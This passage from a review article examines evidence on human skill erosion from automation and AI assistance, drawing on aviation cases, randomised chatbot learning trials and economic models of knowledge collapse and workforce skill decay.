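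The study cannot measure how much skill these pilots had lost, because it has no earlier scores for them and no control group. The tasks also differed in difficulty, and the second pilot in the simulator was told not to point out mistakes, which a real one would do. The best support for the contrast between physical and thinking skills comes from an older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly by instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. Their control of the aircraft had held up well, but their memory for procedures and other thinking skills had deteriorated significantly.

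### The crash of Air France 447

In June 2009 an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One co-pilot made excessive rolling movements and pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft stalled. Although a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, the crew never recognised the stall.

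Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite research on this crash as evidence of skill erosion, but the official French investigation supports a narrower claim. Investigators found that the two co-pilots had never trained in flight to handle an aircraft manually at high altitude, or to apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. The investigators listed this lack of training among several factors, including confusing cockpit displays and a breakdown in teamwork. The co-pilots seem mainly to have lacked a skill they had never had the chance to learn, so the crash provides little evidence about whether experienced pilots forget.

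### What regulators require and what they only advise

The French investigators recommended compulsory, regular exercises in recovering from a stall by hand, including at high altitude. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has since made some manual practice part of the training that airlines must provide. FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) lists the additions:

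- slow flight
- flight without reliable airspeed
- departures and arrivals on instruments
- recovery from extreme attitudes
- prevention of stalls and recovery from them
- recovery from a bounced landing

American and European regulators recommend hand-flying on ordinary passenger flights but do not require it. The FAA encouraged it in January 2013, after flight data showed more manual handling errors, according to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*. A bulletin from the European regulator, EASA (2013), recommended manual flying in simulator training and, when appropriate, on real flights, but did not make it mandatory. The current American guidance, FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), also consists of recommended practices.

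The 2017 alert encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand when conditions permit, and leaves the decision to the captain, who must consider weather, traffic and tiredness. It advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless they have scientific evidence for them. This caution is sensible, because practising on a crowded approach in bad weather could be dangerous and nobody has established how many hours are enough.

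There is little evidence that the practice works. In the simulator study, the seven pilots whose airline training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training covers a few familiar failures, so pilots do not learn to diagnose an unfamiliar one. With so few pilots, the study could also have missed a real benefit. The FAA also needed more information, and its *SAFO Survey for Training* sets out a plan to ask operators what they had done about the 2017 alert and how they maintain their pilots' proficiency.

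The kind of practice probably matters as much as the amount. Pilots who steer by hand but follow the computer's map and steering commands practice the skills that fade least. To keep the others, they would have to work out the aircraft's position themselves or diagnose an unexpected failure. A simulator is the safest place for this, and Casner and colleagues think simpler computer-based simulators could help too. They also suggest having pilots follow the automation more actively, but doubt whether people can keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

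### Checking the person as well as the work

The accountants' loss of skill was discovered only because managers removed the software for an unrelated reason. If they had kept it, the tax office would have kept receiving correct forms and had no reason to ask whether the accountants understood them. In aviation, researchers can switch off the automation in a simulator without endangering anyone, and investigators can reconstruct a pilot's actions from flight recorders.

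Aviation also had institutions that could make practice mandatory. Airlines already trained and tested their pilots regularly, so the FAA could add manoeuvres to an existing programme. The rule applied equally to competing airlines, and crashes showed the danger of neglecting these skills. The accounting company had to pay for any practice itself, and the accounting manager described profit margins in the business as very thin. Its errors were also easier to fix, since consultants could correct a tax report months later.

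The company could still have required practice, and it did make training compulsory once the errors were discovered. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues observe that an organisation is unlikely to do so while everything seems to be going well, unless it is under outside pressure, as it may be in hospitals. Each accountant could, for example, have worked out just one client's depreciation by hand every year and compared the result with the software's. This would have given them some practice, tested the software, and probably revealed, before the company switched systems, the step they didn't know about.

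## Controlled experiments on learning and persistence after chatbot help

The studies of accountants and pilots covered years of automation but had no baseline or control group. Experiments with chatbots have control groups but cover much shorter periods. Researchers decide at random who gets help, then take it away and test everyone, often within the hour. Some found that people did worse alone after using a chatbot. Others found no loss, or a gain that seemed to last at least a week. Part of the difference probably comes from how people used the chatbot.

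### Three trials with a GPT-5 assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, which began with sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 and became harder. About half had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5 for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given it the solutions in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right answer. Everyone did the last three problems without the assistant.

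Participants could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on their answers, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that a participant had stopped trying.

The researchers repeated the fractions trial with 667 people and ran a third trial, on reading comprehension, with 201 people. The readers answered five practice questions for the SAT, an American college admissions test, with or without the assistant, and then all of them answered three more without it.

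| Unaided test | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All three differences in solve rates are statistically significant. The difference in skipping is significant in the first fractions trial and the reading trial, but not in the second fractions trial (p = 0.24).

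### How an exclusion rule inflated the first result

The 17-point gap in the first trial is probably too large. Liu and colleagues wanted only people who could do basic fractions, so they excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But participants with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) and only six of the 191 in the AI group (3%). The exclusions therefore removed many of the weakest participants from the control group but few from the AI group.

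The exclusions could explain the whole gap. If none of the excluded people would have solved any of the test problems, including them would bring both groups' averages to about 55%. This assumption is extreme, but people who had solved at most two of 12 practice problems would probably not have done well on the test.

In the second trial, everyone did three easy problems before the assistant appeared, and the researchers excluded anyone who solved none of them. This removed similar shares of the AI group (11.7%) and the control group (12.9%). The control group also had a side panel, which showed worked solutions they had already seen. It disappeared when the assistant did, so both groups saw the same change of screen before the test. The gap was now six points (p = 0.019), which is the better estimate of the effect on fractions. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, it was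 seven points (78% against 85%).

Even this gap may partly reflect memory of a single problem. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared during practice. Someone who had worked it out, or got it wrong and read the correction, was more likely to remember it than someone who had copied the answer.

### Less effort or less practice?

The control group in the second trial had attempted 11 fraction problems themselves before the test, while many people in the AI group had copied answers. The control group may therefore have done better because it had more practice. If so, using the AI did not harm what people already knew, but the AI group missed a chance to improve.

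Missed practice is a less convincing explanation for the reading result. Five questions can hardly improve an adult's reading comprehension, although they may teach the format of the test. The AI group also skipped more questions. Liu and colleagues counted answers given in under five seconds as skips too, because nobody could have read the texts that fast. The extra skipping could account for up to about half of the 13-point gap, and it suggests that some people were trying less hard.

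Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of persistence. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before. People who get answers without struggling also don't find out what they could have managed by themselves. Both explanations are plausible, but the trials did not test either. Participants also earned the same whether they tried or not. A caseworker whose mistake could leave a family without food assistance has more reason to persist, so these skip rates may not apply to her.

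### Hints and direct answers

At the end of the second fractions trial, people in the AI group said how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no assistant | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for answers did worst, while those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed from the start. Their scores on the three easy problems were similar, though such a short test could have missed differences. The people who ignored the assistant scored 12 points higher than the control group, although neither group had help from AI. They were probably already more able or more motivated, and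 those who asked for answers may have been less so.

Experiments that assign the type of help at random provide better evidence. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found six that steered some learners away from simply collecting answers, for example by having the AI withhold them or requiring learners to take notes. In four, this raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, written guidance made students paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not improve their exam results. In the sixth, students learned about as much from a specially designed tutor as from ordinary ChatGPT.

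*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some students practised maths with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which gave hints designed by teachers instead of full solutions. A third group had no AI.

During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than without AI. The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed this harm, but its large practice gains did not carry over to the exam.

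Bastani and colleagues conclude that students without the safeguards tried to use the AI as a crutch during practice. A more accurate model would not necessarily prevent this. The assistant in Liu and colleagues' study had the correct solutions from the start, and people still did worse after using it.

### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested people on something new to them, whereas the adults in the fractions trials had met fractions before. They recruited 52 software developers who used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

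Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%. Shen, who did the work on a fellowship at Anthropic, and Tamkin, who works there, report a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01) and was largest on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this could be chance. Everyone in the AI group completed both programs, while four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time on the second.

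Mistakes may have helped the control group learn. Developers without AI typically ran into three errors while programming, compared with one for developers with AI. Some of these errors occurred only when someone had misunderstood how Trio works, so fixing them required learning what the quiz later tested.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

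| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
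| Repeatedly had it check or repair their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the control group. Using AI does not seem to have reduced their learning, but they did not clearly learn more than people without it. The seven who asked only about concepts were nearly as fast as those who handed everything over to the AI. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored no better on the quiz than those who pasted it, which suggests that understanding the code mattered more than the time spent on it.

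These groups are tiny, and the developers' own choices determined who was in each. Someone who already understood similar libraries might ask better questions and also do better on the quiz. The researchers also paid everyone a flat fee and told them to work as fast as possible, and nobody needed Trio for their job. Developers who expected to use it the next day might have asked for more explanations.

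The result matters most if people still have to check the code. Shen and Tamkin argue that a person supervising an AI programmer must be able to find faults. They expect tools that do more of the programming to reduce learning further, though their experiment did not include one.

### Trials that found a gain or no loss

Contractor and Reyes also ran their own experiment, with 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use AI, while a control group could not. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the control group scored 56.3% and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later, the control group scored 50.0% and the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, although this smaller difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

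The immediate gain may be partly due to cheating, because students in the AI group were more likely to admit breaking the rules during the first test. Excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so this problem does not affect the later result.

Time spent on the task probably explains much of the contrast with the fractions trials. Both groups at Middlebury spent about 33 minutes on it, so AI did not shorten their studying. Students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. They also earned lottery tickets for right answers, which gave them a reason to learn. Students doing ordinary homework can use AI to finish early, and Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that wider use of AI will raise learning overall.

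Most of the students who used AI had it explain things. Only 9%, or about six people, relied on it purely to do the work. The essays students wrote with AI were rated far above the control group's, but the advantage was gone when they wrote without it a week later.

Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other randomised studies and found that access to AI raised unaided test scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. Harm is therefore not the usual result in experiments, though many of them tested tools built for teaching, which are less likely to give students the answer.

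*StudentBench* (2026) found that AI tutors and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material for the GRE, a US graduate school admissions exam. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), pupils revising for science exams in British schools scored 0.33 standard deviations higher with an AI tutoring platform than with their usual revision. But 31% of the pupils never took the final test, and more dropped out of the control group than the AI group, which could have distorted the result.

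*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) used a work-related problem instead of a lesson. People who had solved the problem with AI did no worse when they later answered questions about it without AI, and less educated participants did slightly better. Because the questions came immediately afterwards and covered the same problem, they tested what people had taken in, not whether they could solve a new problem.

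### From minutes to years

A short randomised trial can show that using a chatbot changed what people did soon afterwards, but not whether that change grows with daily use, stays the same or fades as people learn when to ask for help. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so even the effect on the following day is unknown. A six-point loss after 15 minutes can't be scaled up to estimate the loss over a career. A programmer who learns little about Trio on the first day may learn it over the next month as problems arise, or may hand those problems to the assistant too.

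A low score after chatbot help can also have different causes. People may simply have made less effort, as the skipped reading questions suggest, in which case a break or a better reason to try might restore their performance. The developers' low quiz scores more likely reflect a skill they never acquired, since none of them had used Trio before, and they would need to practise to improve. None of these trials shows the loss of an established skill. Someone who could multiply fractions at the start of a 15-minute session has not forgotten how by the end, even if she is less willing to do it. Researchers could separate effort from learning by paying for right answers and testing people again the next day. If the gap disappeared, effort would be the more likely explanation.

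Longer studies provide less clear evidence. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), researchers gave some students in a university course on mathematical proofs earlier access to AI tools. Those students got better homework scores but did no better or worse on the next exam, which they took without AI. Later, when students chose how much to use the tools, those who used the chatbot more got lower exam scores. They also tended to be less confident at the start, so the chatbot may not have caused the lower scores. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with a maths-learning platform over almost three years after ChatGPT's release, and concludes that AI reduced study time and the knowledge students gained. It covers a much longer period than any of the trials, but its students were not randomly assigned to use AI.

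The closest thing to a trial of professional work lasted three months. A team including the economist David Autor randomly gave AI drafting tools to some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms, according to The Signal, a newsletter about AI. When the lawyers later worked without AI, those who had used it outperformed the others by 0.32 standard deviations. The advantage was concentrated among senior lawyers, for whom it was 0.45 standard deviations. Junior lawyers who had used AI produced both more good work and more poor work than the control group. Contractor and Reyes likewise report that the seniors improved and the juniors did not. Autor's registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, combined the tool with training in how to use it, so a firm that only bought the software might see a smaller benefit.

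The team thinks people may need some expertise before AI can help them build lasting skill. A senior lawyer can learn by comparing the AI's draft with hundreds she has written herself, but a junior lawyer has fewer to draw on. The junior lawyer may never catch up if AI writes most of her drafts from now on, though three months is too short to tell.

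## Economic models of skill loss and shared knowledge

Economists have used mathematical models to explore what might happen if a whole profession relies on AI for decades. Some cover a community's shared knowledge, and others cover the skills of a firm's staff. The models show only what follows from their assumptions. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has measured how fast people lose skills over many years of relying on AI.

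*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows that AI can help everyone who uses it and still, in the long run, destroy the knowledge that good decisions depend on.

### Learning as a by-product

In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, and context-specific knowledge, which concerns one case. For a doctor, these might be how a disease works and a particular patient's symptoms. A doctor who studies a case learns mainly about the patient, but also a little about the disease that later doctors can use. Her contribution to general knowledge is tiny, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to study. If AI tells her about the patient, she studies less and contributes less to general knowledge. That knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear, so someone has to keep renewing it.

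Let *X* be the precision of the community's general knowledge (1 divided by the variance of its best estimate) and *T* the precision of the AI's advice about a case. Each person estimates the general facts and the facts of her own case. An estimate is good enough if it falls within one unit of the truth. An estimate of precision *z* does so with probability *G*(*z*) = 2Φ(√*z*) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if both estimates are good enough.

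Effort *e* costs *e*ᶜ/*c*, where *c* is above 1. With the remaining parameters set to 1, a person studies until a little more effort would cost as much as it adds:

*e*ᶜ⁻¹ = *G*(*X*) × *g*(1 + *e* + *T*)

Here *g* is the slope of *G*, or how much a little extra precision improves the chance of being right, and the 1 is what she knows about the case before she studies it. The right-hand side rises with *X*, because learning about a case is worth more to someone who understands the field. It falls with *T*, because the AI has already given her much of what studying would reveal.

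The next cohort of decision-makers then inherits a stock *X*′:

1/*X*′ = *S* + 1/(*X* + *E*)

*E* is the total public learning from everyone's effort, and *S* is the variance added by the drift in general knowledge from one cohort to the next.

Whether a collapse can sustain itself depends on the cost exponent *c*. When *X* is close to zero, offsetting the losses from drift takes public learning of about *S* × *X*². The effort people choose is proportional to *X* raised to the power 1/(2(*c* − 1)). If *c* is below 1.25, that power is greater than 2, so effort shrinks faster than the learning needed and a small stock dwindles to nothing, whereas a small stock grows back if *c* is above 1.25. Collapse is therefore stable only if a 1% fall in the reward for effort makes people cut their effort by more than 4%.

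### Six cohorts with an AI adviser

One example has *c* = 1.2, *S* = 0.1 and a group of 10,000 people who share what they learn. Without AI, *X* settles near 5.7 and 67.1% of decisions succeed. The group then gets an AI with *T* = 1, whose advice is as informative as what people already know about a case before they study it.

| Cohort | General knowledge (*X*) | Decisions that succeed |
|---|---|---|
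| Before AI | 5.7 | 67.1% |
| First with AI | 5.7 | 82.8% |
| Second | 3.7 | 79.6% |
| Third | 2.7 | 76.0% |
| Fourth | 2.2 | 72.6% |
| Fifth | 1.8 | 69.5% |
| Sixth | 1.6 | 66.7% |

The first cohort gets good advice and inherits all the knowledge of people who had to study. But it cuts its own effort by more than 98%, and total public learning falls from 7.6 to 0.11. The sixth cohort does slightly worse than people did before AI. The tenth succeeds 58% of the time, and the rate keeps falling towards zero in later cohorts.

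Each cohort in this example is right to use the AI's advice, even though doing so leaves later cohorts worse off. The sixth cohort has inherited so little general knowledge that it would succeed only about 54% of the time without the AI.

With these numbers, general knowledge survives only if *T* stays below about 0.56. In the long run, about 44% of decisions would still succeed if *T* were just below that point, but none would if it were just above. The model does not specify how many years a cohort lasts, so it cannot be used to predict when any of this would happen.

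### Which assumptions matter

The result depends heavily on how strongly people cut their effort. If the cost exponent is 1.5 instead of 1.2, the same AI lowers *X* only from 9.8 to 9.2, and the success rate rises permanently from 69% to 84%. The higher exponent also makes people in this example study more to begin with. The chatbot experiments found some loss of effort but did not estimate how sharply people respond to a smaller reward for learning. Acemoglu and colleagues expect a weaker response in professions such as medicine, where compulsory training sets a minimum. Even there, they show that a sufficiently accurate AI would eventually do more harm than good.

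Sharing matters almost as much. If 100,000 people pool what they learn instead of 10,000, the AI with *T* = 1 no longer causes a collapse, and the long-run success rate is about 71%, compared with 68% without AI. Better sharing always helps in this model, but it may not when AI does the pooling. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study an AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting those beliefs reliably improves learning. Aggregators trained on local or topic-specific data do better than a single global one.

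The model also assumes that knowledge about a case is worthless without general knowledge. This is hard to accept for some advice, since a patient who takes the right pill may recover without knowing why it works. If a fifth of a decision's value came from getting the case right, whatever the state of general knowledge, people would always have some reason to study, so *X* could not fall to zero. In the example, it would still fall to about 0.13, and the average value of a decision would drop from 67% to 36% of the maximum.

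A more important assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in two extensions. In the first, more accurate AI also helps people pool their knowledge, but very accurate AI still erodes the stock of general knowledge unless this benefit grows fast enough. In the second, AI produces a steady flow of new general knowledge, so the stock never reaches zero, although more accurate advice still reduces it. They think such a flow is realistic where a computer can check the answer, as in games, searches for better algorithms and formal proofs.

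In the example, a flow of AI-generated knowledge equal to about 4% of the public learning that people used to produce would keep the success rate at its old level of 67%. This small flow is enough because the AI's advice makes up for much of the lost knowledge. To keep the rate at the first cohort's 83%, the AI would have to replace nearly everything people had contributed. So the case for an outright collapse is weak in fields where AI makes discoveries, but the case for a loss compared with the early gains is stronger.

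Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects to a different simplification, the assumption that everyone is identical, lives for one period and learns only for private benefit. Real communities include older experts who teach, write textbooks and correct errors because they care about the next generation or their reputation. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, whose long lives after childbearing help human groups pass on what they know. Mathematically, such experts add to general knowledge in the same way as the AI-generated flow, so about 4% of the old public learning would again hold the success rate at 67%.

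This objection is serious, but it faces Bainbridge's problem of the first generation. If juniors study much less, there may be nobody to replace today's experts, and the flow that Robbins relies on would also stop.

In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer argues that the danger is greater than the model suggests. Firms can sell predictions about individuals but earn little from checking claims or adding to common knowledge, so financial markets reward the kind of learning that AI already favours. Fetzer wants public and community institutions that verify and share knowledge, which would work like a larger group in the model. The argument about incentives is plausible, but Fetzer does not measure how strong those incentives are.

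Some evidence suggests that people are contributing less to shared knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research finding that activity fell on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, as people turned to AI for help. Wikipedia shows a similar pattern on topics that ChatGPT covers well. But the public loses very little when a programmer stops posting common questions. To test the model, researchers would need to find out whether people have also stopped working out and publishing answers to new problems.

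### Limiting the accuracy of AI

If very accurate advice discourages learning, a government could make the advice less accurate by adding random noise, a policy that Acemoglu and colleagues examine. The government would first suppress the advice altogether until general knowledge had recovered, then allow it again with a permanent cap on its precision.

In the example, the best permanent cap is about *T* = 0.2. Decisions would then succeed 69% of the time in the long run, only two percentage points more than without AI. The first cohort would succeed 71% of the time, compared with 83% with uncapped AI. The first four cohorts would do better without the cap, the fifth would do about equally well either way, and later cohorts would do better with it.

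Acemoglu and colleagues nevertheless rank the cap first because they judge a policy by average welfare over an endless future, so the welfare of any finite number of cohorts does not affect the average. This simplifies the mathematics but is a contentious way to choose a policy. A health minister would have to tell today's patients that their doctors were deliberately being given worse advice to benefit people who might live several generations later. Robbins likens the idea to spoiling a food supply so that children learn to forage.

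The initial ban may also be unnecessary. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, presents the two phases as generally necessary, but according to the research paper, a community with enough general knowledge can skip the first. In the example, a cap of 0.2 would let the stock recover by itself unless *X* had fallen below about 0.01. With *T* = 1, *X* would take roughly a thousand cohorts to fall that far.

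A regulator would also have to know where to set the cap. The best level for a group of 100,000 is about 0.7, but the same cap would destroy general knowledge in a group of 10,000. Nobody has measured the size of such groups or the other quantities the calculation needs, and they probably differ between fields such as tax law and surgery. Users could also switch to a foreign or unregulated system that had no cap.

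Other policies would address the same problem with less harm. Professions could require some unaided practice, which would make effort depend less on its immediate reward. Governments could pay for open repositories and for experts to maintain them. The MIT Stone Center also suggests looking for other ways to reduce reliance on AI recommendations, though its summary gives no examples. These are better places to start than capping AI accuracy, because a cap would make some correct advice wrong and little is known about where to set it.

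### The augmentation trap

A firm might seem to have a better reason than a community to protect knowledge, because it profits from the skills of its staff. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, explain why it may still let those skills decay. In their model, someone decides what share *u* of a worker's tasks to give to AI. The worker's skill *s* starts at 1, its maximum, and gradually moves towards 1 − *u*, so a worker who hands over half her work ends up with half her potential skill. For a tool that helps everyone equally, whatever their skill, output is:

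output = *s* + *au* − *u*²

Here *a* is the strength of the tool. The last term is included because people delegate the easiest tasks first, so each further task brings less benefit. Its size can vary in the full model. The best choice of *u* is (*a* − *k*/(*d* + *k*))/2, where *k* is how fast skill changes and *d* is the decision-maker's discount rate. More impatient people have a higher *d* and delegate more.

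Suppose that *a* = 1, *k* = 0.3, and workers' pay follows their output. The table compares a worker who chooses for herself and has a discount rate of 0.1 with a manager who chooses for her and has a rate of 0.5, perhaps because he expects to change jobs soon.

| Who decides | Share of work given to AI | Output at first | Output in the long run | Total value to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
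| The worker | 12.5% | 1.11 | 0.98 | 10.2 |
| The manager | 31% | 1.21 | 0.90 | 9.8 |

The worker ends up slightly less productive than she was before AI, but her choice is still sensible because the early gains are worth more to her than the later loss. Caosun and Aral call this steady-state loss. The manager's choice leaves the worker worse off over her whole career than if the firm had never adopted the tool, which they call the augmentation trap. The trap can also arise when a patient manager ignores the value of her skill to other employers.

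The firm's ordinary figures would not reveal the trap in time, because output rises at first in both cases, and rises most where the eventual loss is greatest. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends the argument from individual workers to whole cohorts of staff and finds that wage savings are just as uninformative. It recommends periodically testing people without AI, as researchers did with the Polish doctors and the airline pilots.

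The outcome also depends on how people use the tool. When AI drafts reports from a template, a senior consultant gains little more than a beginner. When it helps with a client's strategy, her experience lets her ask better questions and reject weak answers, so her skill stays valuable and there is more reason to maintain it. Caosun and Aral find that when AI's benefit depends less on expertise, staff can split into two groups, with experienced workers reaching their full potential and beginners losing all their skill. A small change in a manager's incentives can decide which group a worker ends up in.

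Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, reach a similar conclusion about beginners, using invented numbers. A low-skilled worker earns 15 by giving a training task to AI and 10 by doing it herself. She should usually do it herself, because this gives her a 30% chance of becoming highly skilled, and a skilled worker earns 100 for solving a novel problem. Repetitive tasks teach her little, so she should delegate them. This advice depends on the assumption that AI earns only 1 on novel problems. The financial case for training her weakens as AI gets better at them.

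### Workers as a fallback

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) examines how much a firm should involve workers in a task that AI usually does better. Involving them lowers output now but preserves the skills they would need to take over if the AI fails.

Singh and colleagues distinguish between a more capable AI, which produces better work when it functions, and a more reliable one, which functions more often. Greater reliability makes skills harder to preserve because workers get less practice in taking over. With the values in their illustrations, a worker whose AI fails 45% of the time keeps her skill if the firm involves her in 57% of the work. If the AI fails 10% of the time, the firm must involve her in 86% of the work. These figures illustrate Bainbridge's warning that the most successful automation may need the most operator training.

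A firm whose workers cannot leave involves the least skilled of them most, because they have the most to learn and bringing them up to an adequate level costs the firm little. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm needs a fallback less often and involves them less. A more capable AI does not change this decision, because the quality of its work does not matter when the AI is not working.

Job mobility can reverse the pattern. If firms have to pay similar wages for similar skills, they compete for staff by offering jobs in which people learn. Extra skill is worth most to workers who are already good, and involving them reduces output only slightly because they are nearly as good as the AI. Firms may therefore invest in these workers and neglect the weakest. Mobility can also reduce overall investment, because rivals may hire the workers a firm has trained. Singh and colleagues find that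 this happens when workers care little about how much they will learn in a job.

These results depend partly on the model's assumptions that people learn best from a system that mostly works but sometimes fails, and that anyone at least as good as the AI keeps her skill without practice. The cases of the accountants and pilots give reason to doubt the second assumption.

Unreliable AI can lower productivity even if nobody loses any skill. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) show that improving an AI's good answers, without making failures rarer, can reduce average productivity. People put in less effort when the good answers improve, which reduces what they produce when the AI fails. A firm that tracks only the average quality of its AI's output would not anticipate this decline.

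### Lost apprenticeships

Much professional skill is tacit, meaning that experts can't fully explain it, and beginners learn it by working beside them. The models discussed so far leave this out and treat learning as something a person does alone. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models what happens when machines take over the routine work that beginners do in exchange for this learning.

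The best experts have far more applicants than training places. A beginner would gladly pay for a place, since it would raise her earnings for decades. But she has no savings, and no bank will accept her future skill as security for a loan, so the most she can offer is to work for nothing. Automation makes her labour less valuable, and the expert replaces some beginners with machines. The expert has no reason to consider the income those beginners would have earned or the people they would later have taught.

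Those beginners may still find work, but with less able experts, so they learn less and later pass on less themselves. Output rises immediately because the machines are productive, but the best methods spread more slowly. In Ide's basic model, long-run growth depends on how many beginners each expert takes on. With one set of illustrative values, growth is about 30% per generation when each expert takes on an average of 1.7 beginners, and falls to about 22% if automation reduces that number to 1.5.

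Automation can also have the opposite effect. If machines save experts enough time, they can run more projects and take on more beginners in total. New kinds of work for beginners would help too, and automating tasks that teach nothing does no harm. Ide thinks displacement is the stronger force so far, but the employment evidence is mixed. Several studies found that junior workers have fared relatively badly in occupations exposed to AI, while a Danish study found that chatbots had little measurable effect on earnings. None of these studies tracked whom displaced juniors ended up learning from.

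Evidence from outside AI makes the mechanism plausible. Economists who finished their doctorates in a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions, and their research was still weaker years later. Counts of entry-level jobs would miss such an effect. To detect it, researchers would have to track which firms and mentors train juniors.

### Whether adoption can be reversed

A profession that comes to regret relying on AI may find it hard to stop. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who copy colleagues who seem to be doing better. Those who work alone gradually approach full skill, and those who use AI gradually lose theirs. Work done with full skill is worth 1, and work done with AI is worth *b*, whoever uses it.

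In the simplest version, a population of experts adopts AI only when *b* exceeds 1. But once everyone depends on AI, the population does not switch back as soon as *b* falls below 1, because someone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill, does poor work for a while and attracts no imitators. With Lambiotte's standard values, *b* must drop below 0.32 before enough people persist without AI for the population to switch back. At that point, AI is less than a third as good as the experts it displaced.

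This threshold depends on how fast people relearn a skill, not on how fast they forget it. If they relearn twice as quickly, the population returns once *b* falls below 0.49, so retraining makes it easier to go back. Lambiotte expects that AI tools designed to keep users mentally active would slow forgetting without changing the threshold, so they would mainly delay dependence.

A temporary advantage can cause lasting dependence. In one set of simulations, *b* was 0.6 and few people used AI. It then rose to 1.2, as it might during a period of low prices, and later returned to 0.6. When *b* stayed at 1.2 for 15 time units, people went back to working alone, but when it stayed there for 17, most were still using AI long afterwards. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, the advantage would have to last roughly four months to have this effect. That figure is only an illustration,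 because Lambiotte did not fit the model to data.

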